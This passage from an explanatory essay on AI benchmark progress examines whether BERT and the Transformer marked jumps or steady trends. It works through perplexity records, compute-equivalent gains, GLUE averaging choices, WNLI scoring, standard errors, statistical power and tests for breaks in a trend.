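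This evidence still covers only one task. Both LSTMs were trained on reviews, which made them unusually well suited to judging whether a review is positive, while BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia. MultiNLI, where BERT's gain was three times GPT's, might show a real break if it had a longer history, but the benchmark is too recent.

### Perplexity, a longer record

Researchers have measured language models in the same way for much longer, by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the words that actually came next:

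perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the actual next word. A lower perplexity is better. If a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20, the same as if it picked at random from 20 words.

The Penn Treebank, which consists largely of newspaper articles, is a common test text. In online debates about AI forecasting in 2021, people who saw progress as steady used Penn Treebank results to argue that GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger language model from 2020, was less of a break than people thought. GPT-3 was below the trend on a chart of the best perplexity over time, but ordinary progress would have reached the same value in another one or two years. Others later made a similar claim about the Transformer, the design behind GPT and BERT. They saw no sudden drop in perplexity when it arrived, only a possible change of slope,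 and a change in how researchers measured perplexity might also explain that.

BERT can't be placed on such a chart. Devlin and colleagues report a perplexity of 3.23 for a model of BERT-large's size, but that model predicted hidden words using the text on both sides. This is much easier than predicting the next word, so the figure isn't comparable with the Penn Treebank record. Perplexity can still help show whether the switch to the Transformer, between ELMo and GPT, was a break.

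### What the Transformer was worth

A more careful way to use the record is to measure how much computation a model needs to reach a given perplexity. A new design that needs half as much has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated such gains from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started with a formula that predicts a model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) from its number of parameters and the amount of training text. They then added the assumption that each parameter and each word of text becomes more effective by a constant percentage every year, and fitted the formula to the data.

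"Algorithmic progress in language models" found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which the paper describes as nearly two years of progress. A factor of 7.2 is about 2.8 halvings, which take about 24 months at 8.4 months each. But the interval for the Transformer's gain runs from 3.3 to 45.7, or from about 1.2 to 3.9 years at the same pace.

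Ho and colleagues also compared the pace before and after several cutoff years. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, but only marginally faster after most other cutoffs. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but say their test could easily miss a smaller one. They attribute 79 per cent of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 Transformer to the larger model and about 21 per cent to better methods.

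This supports the claim that the Transformer left no visible break, but less strongly than it seems. The formula assumes that methods improve smoothly over time, so it is poorly suited to finding a jump. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it can't give reliable estimates for short periods or single inventions, and that experiments are better for these.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes on the same kind of text and measured how much computation each needed to reach a given target. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, the factor is about 77 at the amounts of computation typical of 2017, and 352 at those typical of 2023.

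On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the improvement in methods that Gundlach and colleagues identified up to 2023. Most other inventions each cut the computation needed by less than half. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods is more "punctuated" than a smooth exponential trend, with long periods of small refinements and rare changes of architecture.

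The number of years that the factor of 77 represents depends heavily on the rate of progress used to convert it. At the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated, a 77-fold gain would take 4.4 years, but that pace includes the Transformer's own contribution. All the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues count together give a factor of about 9.5 over eleven years, and at that pace the same gain would take about 21 years. Neither figure strictly follows AI Impacts' method, because both rates include years after the Transformer appeared.

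The factors of 77 and 352 are both extrapolations, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, compared with BERT-large's 340 million. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, the experiments are compatible with a smooth chart of perplexity. Most models were small in 2017 and 2018, so switching to a Transformer brought a moderate gain at first. The gain grew as developers used more computation, which appears on a chart as a steeper slope rather than a sudden drop.

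It also means that no single number of years describes the Transformer's value. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers that activate only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but is a constant factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this idea, in which better methods help only as far as there is enough computation to use them. Even a sudden leap in methods would then produce slow progress in results.

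The Transformer architecture cannot explain why BERT beat GPT, because GPT was already a Transformer, with about as many parameters as BERT-base. Any break the architecture caused came with GPT in June 2018 or in the years afterwards, as models grew.

### Can a trend predict what a model will be able to do?

Critics of the Penn Treebank argument replied that hardly anyone cares about perplexity for its own sake. GPT-3 impressed people because it could do some arithmetic and pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. No one had predicted from the perplexity trend when these abilities would appear. A forecaster could extend the trend by two years but could not say what perplexity a model needs to write working programs or support a profitable business.

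The critics also objected to treating the trend as an explanation. A trend continues only if someone finds a new method when the old one stalls. Ratings of Go programs kept rising because AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks, while programs that used tree search alone had stopped improving much. Someone who says AlphaGo was on trend may be right about its rating but overlook the new method.

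Supporters of trend lines answered that they had claimed only that the measured result was predictable, whatever its consequences. They also disputed that perplexity was unrelated to useful abilities. In Google's tests of a chatbot, for example, human ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were increased almost linearly as perplexity fell. The supporters asked critics to name a measurable ability that would jump in future, so that both sides could bet on it. They found it suspicious that progress looked abrupt mainly where it was hard to measure.

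The critics have the stronger argument about what a new model will be able to do. A smooth average can hide abrupt changes in single abilities, and Du and colleagues found some that began only once the loss fell below a threshold. But the supporters are right that an impression of a jump must be backed by measurement, because public attention can change suddenly after a small change in ability.

The objection is weaker against the calculations for BERT, because GLUE and the sentiment treebank measure performance on language tasks directly. Nobody has to guess how perplexity translates into sentiment or inference. The objection does apply to BERT's wider influence. BERT was one or two years ahead on a benchmark, but within about a year it changed how most of the field built its systems, which no trend in the scores could have predicted.

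### The unit in 2026

Researchers still convert new models' gains into time. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. To test whether the model was a leap, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and extended the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend in developing exploits, which are attacks that use a known software weakness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

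Epoch AI also gave 90 per cent intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Intervals are clearly better than a single figure, particularly with such a short trend. The two overlap, but Epoch AI still considers Mythos Preview much better at this kind of work. The difference showed only on harder tests, because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks.

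The seven months in hacking and BERT's 1.7 years on GLUE are not comparable as amounts of progress, because a year represents more progress in a field that moves faster. If hacking abilities were improving three times as fast as language understanding had been, on some common scale, seven months of progress in hacking would equal 21 months in language understanding.

The old objection has also returned. In the comment *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, a podcast host who was undecided on the question, argues that "straight lines on graphs don't preclude huge jumps in practical impact". His example is the ability to find serious, previously unknown weaknesses in important software, for which there was no good benchmark. Epoch AI gave no figure in months for this ability for the same reason. It could count the weaknesses that companies reported, which rose sharply after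 the release, but the companies had also begun to spend far more on looking for them.

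## Which results are compared, averaged and treated as real differences

A gain can be measured in points, as a share of errors, against the gap to human performance or in years of progress, but each of these measures depends on an earlier score. Choosing a different earlier score can change the gain more than choosing a different measure.

On SQuAD 1.1, Peters and colleagues added ELMo to a reading system and raised its F1 from 81.1 to 85.8, removing 24.9 per cent of the gap to 100. But another team's single system had already scored 84.4, and measured against that score, ELMo removed only 9 per cent of the gap. The larger gain is about three times the smaller one in points, share of the gap and log error, so no change of scale reconciles them.

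| Task | ELMo team's baseline | Best earlier single system | With ELMo | Shortfall removed from own baseline | Shortfall removed from best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 81.1 | 84.4 | 85.8 | 25% | 9% |
| Named entities | 90.2 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 21% | 4% |
| Role labelling | 81.4 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 17% | 16% |
| Coreference | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 10% | 10% |
| Five-class sentiment | 51.4 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 7% | 2% |
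| SNLI | 88.0 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 6% | 1% |

The team's baseline and final system differ only in ELMo, so comparing them estimates what ELMo contributes. The comparison with the best earlier system measures how far the record moved, so it is the relevant one for judging whether the record jumped.

Devlin and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of this kind for BERT. They trained a version of BERT-base to process text only from left to right, as GPT does, and dropped the task of predicting whether one sentence follows another. On the MultiNLI development set, BERT-base scored 84.4 and the left-to-right version scored 82.1. GPT also scored 82.1 on the test set, although it was trained on only about a quarter as much text, so BERT's extra text probably contributed little to its MultiNLI score.

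On SQuAD 1.1, the left-to-right copy scored 77.8 and BERT-base scored 88.5. Devlin and colleagues thought this comparison was unfair to the copy, which could not use any words to the right of a possible answer, so they added a BiLSTM on top. This raised the copy's score to 84.9 and reduced the apparent value of BERT's pretraining method from 10.7 points to 3.6.

### Single systems, ensembles and composites

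BERT's lead on SQuAD 1.1 can be anything from 0.1 to 7.4 F1, using only scores published in Devlin and colleagues' paper.

| BERT's entry | Compared with | Gain in F1 | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 91.8 | Best leaderboard ensemble, 91.7 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Single, 91.8 | Best leaderboard single system, 90.5 | 1.3 | 14% |
| Ensemble, 93.2 | Best leaderboard ensemble, 91.7 | 1.5 | 18% |
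| Ensemble, 93.2 | Best published ensemble, 88.5 | 4.7 | 41% |
| Single, 91.8 | ELMo single system, 85.8 | 6.0 | 42% |
| Ensemble, 93.2 | ELMo single system, 85.8 | 7.4 | 52% |

The smallest and largest gains come from comparing a single system with an ensemble, which is misleading because combining systems raises scores considerably. An ensemble of seven BERT models removed 17 per cent of the shortfall left by a single BERT model, about as much as it removed relative to the best earlier ensemble. Combining eleven copies of the ELMo system gained 1.6 F1 over a single copy.

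The other four comparisons are fair, but two (1.3 and 1.5) are against the leaderboard and two (4.7 and 6.0) are against published systems. The leaderboard is the better standard for dating a jump in the record, since its scores existed whether or not anyone had explained them. Published systems are better for measuring how much BERT added to what other researchers could build.

On GLUE, the size of GPT's gain also depends on whether it is compared with one earlier system or many. Without WNLI, the pronoun task, GPT's average is 4.1 points above the best ELMo system's but only 1.1 points above the average of the best earlier results on each task.

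GPT scored below the earlier record on four of the eight tasks, by 1.0 to 5.7 points. If we add GPT's results to the composite and keep the best score on each task, it rises to 76.5, compared with BERT's average of 82.1.

| Comparison, without WNLI | GPT's step | BERT's step |
|---|---|---|
| System with the previous system | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Composite with the previous composite | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| System with the previous composite | 1.1 | 5.6 |

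BERT's step is 1.7 times GPT's in the comparison between systems, 2.2 times between composites, and about five times when each new system is compared with the composite. A composite is hard for a general system to beat because it combines the best specialist result on each task. BERT was the first to beat it on every task, and the last row reflects that. But quoting GPT's 1.1 points next to BERT's 7.0 mixes two different standards.

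### Seventeen answers on WNLI

On WNLI's 146 test questions, GPT gave 78 correct answers and BERT 95. Devlin and colleagues got those 95 by submitting the more common answer to every question. The two answers are equally common in the training set, but one of them is correct for 65 per cent of the test questions, so a system that learns only the training balance will score around 50 per cent.

These 17 answers account for 1.3 points of BERT's step on GLUE, and WNLI also lowers GPT's step, the one before it, by 1.3 points. When Wang and colleagues scored the launch systems, they replaced the WNLI predictions with the more common answer, because no model did better than that. The ELMo system's 70.0 therefore includes a WNLI score of 65.1, while GPT's 72.8 includes only 53.4.

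If OpenAI had also submitted the common answer throughout, GPT would have scored 74.1 with no change to the model. The steps from ELMo to MT-DNN would then be 6.0, 4.1, 6.4 and 3.4 points, instead of 6.0, 2.8, 7.7 and 3.4, and BERT's step would be barely larger than ELMo's. This is the easiest correction to make to the GLUE record, and it clearly supports the staircase view.

Dropping WNLI altogether has a smaller effect. BERT's step falls from 7.7 to 7.2, because each of the other eight tasks counts for an eighth of the average instead of a ninth. Devlin and colleagues calculate the average slightly differently and get 7.0.

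### CoVe, a step that vanishes

CoVe's gain looks like a step in the paper that introduced it but almost disappears on GLUE. McCann and colleagues reported the best results to date on five-class sentiment and on SNLI, where CoVe's lead of 0.1 points is about ten more correct answers in 10,000. CoVe trailed the best earlier system on four other tests: two-way sentiment, the IMDb film reviews, and two versions of a test of sorting questions by topic. On the harder version, it scored 90.2, while a system of hand-written rules scored 97.2.

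Wang and colleagues tested CoVe in four versions of their own system, with and without attention, and with separate or joint training on the tasks. Adding CoVe changed the GLUE score by +0.1, −0.7, −1.3 and −2.5 points. Adding ELMo to the same four versions raised the score by 2.5, 2.6, 3.5 and 4.4 points.

The +0.1 is an average of large changes that cancel out. With separate training and no attention, CoVe gained 2.6 points on sentiment and lost about 5.9 on MultiNLI. The GLUE result may be unfair to CoVe, because McCann and colleagues had built and tuned a network around their vectors, while Wang and colleagues used the same settings for every task. But a gain that depends this much on the surrounding system is weak evidence of a general advance. ELMo gained 2.5 to 4.4 points across all four versions, which is less than the 6.0 points between the CoVe and ELMo systems in the usual list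 of steps.

### What goes into the average

Weighting tasks equally is a convention, and we could instead weight each task by its number of test questions, so that every question counts about the same. QQP, the task about duplicate questions on Quora, has 391,000 of the roughly 425,000 test questions, so it would make up 92 per cent of the score. From the same results, GPT's step over the ELMo system would then be about 5.4 points and BERT's step over GPT about 2.1, whereas BERT's step is the larger one under equal weights. I don't think anyone should use this version, because it is close to a Quora benchmark.

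Another option is to use a different type of mean. The usual arithmetic mean adds n scores and divides by n. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the nth root, and the harmonic mean divides n by the sum of their reciprocals. Both are lower than the arithmetic mean when the scores are uneven. Scores of 90 and 50 have an arithmetic mean of 70, a geometric mean of 67.1 and a harmonic mean of 64.3, while two scores of 70 have a mean of 70 on all three.

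In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) recalculated the leaderboards of May 2021 this way. The human baseline rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE. They concluded that systems had still not reached the human level on SuperGLUE.

However, their numbers don't support blaming the arithmetic mean. On GLUE, they report a geometric mean of 86.9 for people, which matches the ten human scores (counting both halves of MultiNLI). They report 86.3 for the leading system, DeBERTa, but its ten scores give about 90.5. Getting 86.3 requires an eleventh score of about 53, and their harmonic mean implies the same number. This score is almost certainly from GLUE's diagnostic set of difficult sentence pairs, which the official average leaves out and for which the leaderboard had no human score. So people apparently came first because the systems'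 averages included an extra low score that the human average didn't.

On SuperGLUE, Shavrina and Malykh added two diagnostic results for both people and systems. With these, people lead even on the plain sum, 894 to 883. Without them, DeBERTa leads on the geometric mean over the eight official tasks, 89.9 to 89.1. On both benchmarks, the ranking changed because of the extra tests, not the type of mean.

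The type of mean hardly matters for the 2018 steps either. Without WNLI, the geometric mean gives steps of 4.7 points for GPT and 7.8 for BERT, nearly the same ratio as 4.1 and 7.0. The geometric mean fails at the start of the series because averaged GloVe vectors scored 0.0 on CoLA, the grammaticality task, and one zero makes the mean zero. The harmonic mean can't be calculated with a zero score.

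### How much of a gain could be chance

A system's score has a sampling error, just as the human scores do. Suppose a system gets each question right with probability p. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p). The average of n independent answers has a variance n times smaller, so the standard error of an accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is 0.5 points for BERT's 94.9 on the 1,821 sentiment questions and 3.9 points for a score of 65.1 on WNLI's 146 questions. A score usually lies within two standard errors of the system's true accuracy, so WNLI can't distinguish 60 from 67. WNLI's uncertainty alone gives the GLUE average a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is larger than CoVe's gain of 0.1 but far smaller than the gains from ELMo and BERT.

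Two systems that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If d is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, and Δ is the difference in accuracy, then

SE of the difference = √((d − Δ²) / n).

BERT beat the earlier sentiment record by 1.7 points, or 31 questions. If the two systems had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, and the gain would be a little over two standard errors. But they answered the same questions. If they disagreed on 5 per cent of them, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, and the gain would be more than three standard errors. The published scores don't show how often the systems disagreed, so readers can't work out the actual standard error.

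In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated d from the answers of ten strong GLUE systems to find the statistical power of typical comparisons, which is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. By convention, 80 per cent is enough. The smallest gain over the best system of May 2020 that reached this power was 5.3 points on WNLI, 1.6 on MRPC (the news paraphrase task), 1.0 on sentiment, 0.7 on MultiNLI and 0.6 on SQuAD 2.0.

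These thresholds would be somewhat higher for 2018, when lower scores left more room for disagreement. BERT's gains of 4.6 points on MultiNLI and 5.1 on SQuAD 2.0 are many times larger. MT-DNN's gain of 0.7 on sentiment is below the threshold. Card and colleagues collected improvements from papers with systems at or above BERT's level and estimate that only 46 per cent had adequate power. They name BERT as a rare case of work that did much better than the previous record.

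Significance tests have low power on small test sets, so a small true gain passes only when chance makes it look larger. Card and colleagues warn that published gains on such sets therefore tend to be exaggerated. Some of the small steps on a leaderboard may be smaller than they look, or may not exist.

Training also introduces chance, because networks start from random numbers and the same design trained twice will get different scores. Peters and colleagues trained some of their ELMo systems five times. The standard deviation was 0.5 points on five-class sentiment, 0.17 on SNLI and 0.10 in named-entity recognition. ELMo's 0.1-point lead over the best earlier system on SNLI is therefore smaller than the expected difference between two runs of ELMo itself. Its 1.0-point lead on five-class sentiment is two standard deviations.

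Most developers report the best of several runs. Wang and colleagues did three runs and kept the one with the best development score. Devlin and colleagues found BERT-large unstable on small datasets, so they restarted it several times and also chose by development score. They submitted each model to the GLUE server only once, so they did not choose by test score. Choosing the best run probably helped BERT a little on small tasks like RTE, but it can't account for a gain of 8.4 points there.

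### Testing a shape instead of judging it by eye

If most of the steps are real, they could still form either a jump or a staircase. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* used an algorithm to sort curves of record results over time by shape. The 1,079 curves came from 654 benchmarks in language and vision, and each had at least five results over at least a year. About 43 per cent resembled continuous growth, 35 per cent rose early and then flattened, and 22 per cent stagnated before a burst. In language, gains were modest until 2018, and large ones clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019.

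So bursts are common enough that one in 2018 would be unremarkable. But the study measures each gain as a share of the total rise from the first result to the last, so a past gain's share shrinks as the record rises. BERT's gain of 7.7 points is 55 per cent of the rise from ELMo's 70.0 to the 83.9 reached in May 2019, 42 per cent of the rise to July's 88.4, and 37 per cent of the rise to DeBERTa's 90.8 in 2021.

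The top of a curve can also flatten because of saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found high or very high saturation on 29 of 60 benchmarks, and less saturation on benchmarks with larger test sets. Its saturation index replaces the test set size n with √n when calculating standard errors, so that a few huge test sets don't dominate. On the sentiment task, that would raise the standard error of BERT's score from 0.5 to 3.4 points. The index can rank benchmarks, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a single gain is real.

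A more formal method is to fit several curves and compare them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for five benchmarks of recent language models, each with 7 to 10 record scores. He fitted a straight line and two S-curves, the symmetrical logistic and the Gompertz, which slows down more gradually than it speeds up. He compared them by AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better).

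On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the AIC values were 25.9 for the logistic, 26.1 for the Gompertz and 27.0 for the line, which is practically a tie. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they were 16.7 and 16.8 for the S-curves and 29.6 for the line. This gap is less decisive than it looks, because there are only eight data points and the curves have four parameters. The standard small-sample correction to AIC cuts the S-curves' lead from 12.9 to about 2, or reverses it if the noise level is also counted as a parameter. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best curve levels off at an impossible 104 per cent.

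Curves that fit past data about equally well can also give very different forecasts. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-curve to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. The S-curve fitted more closely than METR's exponential curve, though it had more parameters, and it predicted a plateau in the near future. In November 2026, METR reported that the length of tasks models could complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

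Other tests, such as the Chow test, check for a break in the trend. A Chow test fits one line to all the data, then separate lines before and after a date, and checks whether the separate lines fit better by more than chance would explain. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, tried every possible date with at least three models on each side. It found a break in December 2025, after which the doubling time fell from 14.0 months to 3.0, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 5.0. The interval would have been narrower, 2.3 to 4.8, if the date had been fixed in advance. Picking BERT as the break because it stands out on a chart is also a way of searching for the date, so it adds the same kind of uncertainty.

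*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that with enough data the usual break tests also reject a single line when the true trend is a smooth curve, so a detected break need not be abrupt. Whether a change counts as an acceleration also depends on the threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the factor of 2 it required. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which fits eight trends, points out that more frequent releases can look like faster progress if the record stays flat between releases.

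### A handful of points

Four GLUE records are spaced exactly four months apart: ELMo (70.0), GPT (72.8), BERT (80.5) and the first MT-DNN (82.7). A logistic curve, which has four parameters (floor, ceiling, midpoint and steepness), passes through all four scores with a floor of 69.7, a ceiling of 82.9 and a midpoint in early August 2018. But a straight line with a jump of 5.2 points between June and October also comes within 0.2 points of each score.

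The S-curve and the line with a jump differ mainly during the rise. In mid-August 2018, the S-curve is at about 76.8, while the line is at 73.9 if it has not jumped yet. A record from that month could have distinguished them, but the score table has none. In general, an S-curve approaches a jump as it gets steeper, so only scores from within the rise can distinguish the two.

Later scores help a little. The record passed the S-curve's ceiling in April 2019, which rules out that particular curve. With the records of April, May and July 2019 there are seven points, still too few for the rule of three on each side, because only ELMo and GPT come before BERT. A simpler test adds a single jump at BERT to a straight line and keeps the slope the same on both sides:

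F = (squared misses of the line − squared misses with a jump) / (squared misses with a jump / (n − 3))

The larger F is, the less likely it is that the jump only fits noise.

| GLUE records used | Estimated jump at BERT | F | F needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, as published | 3.9 points | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Without July 2019 | 5.7 points | 86 | 10.1 |
| All seven, everyone given 65.1 on WNLI | 4.4 points | 14 | 7.7 |

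With the published scores, a straight line rising 12.3 points a year fits every record to within 2.3 points, and the jump is not statistically significant. It becomes significant if one score is left out or if one task with 146 questions is neutralised. These F values also overstate the evidence for a jump, because BERT's date was not chosen blindly and a series of records can only go up.

Even the significant results don't show that progress came in a jump, because a gradual bend explains most of what a jump does. In the version with WNLI neutralised, a straight line leaves a squared error of 8.1. A jump reduces it to 1.8, and a parabola with the same number of parameters reduces it to 2.7.
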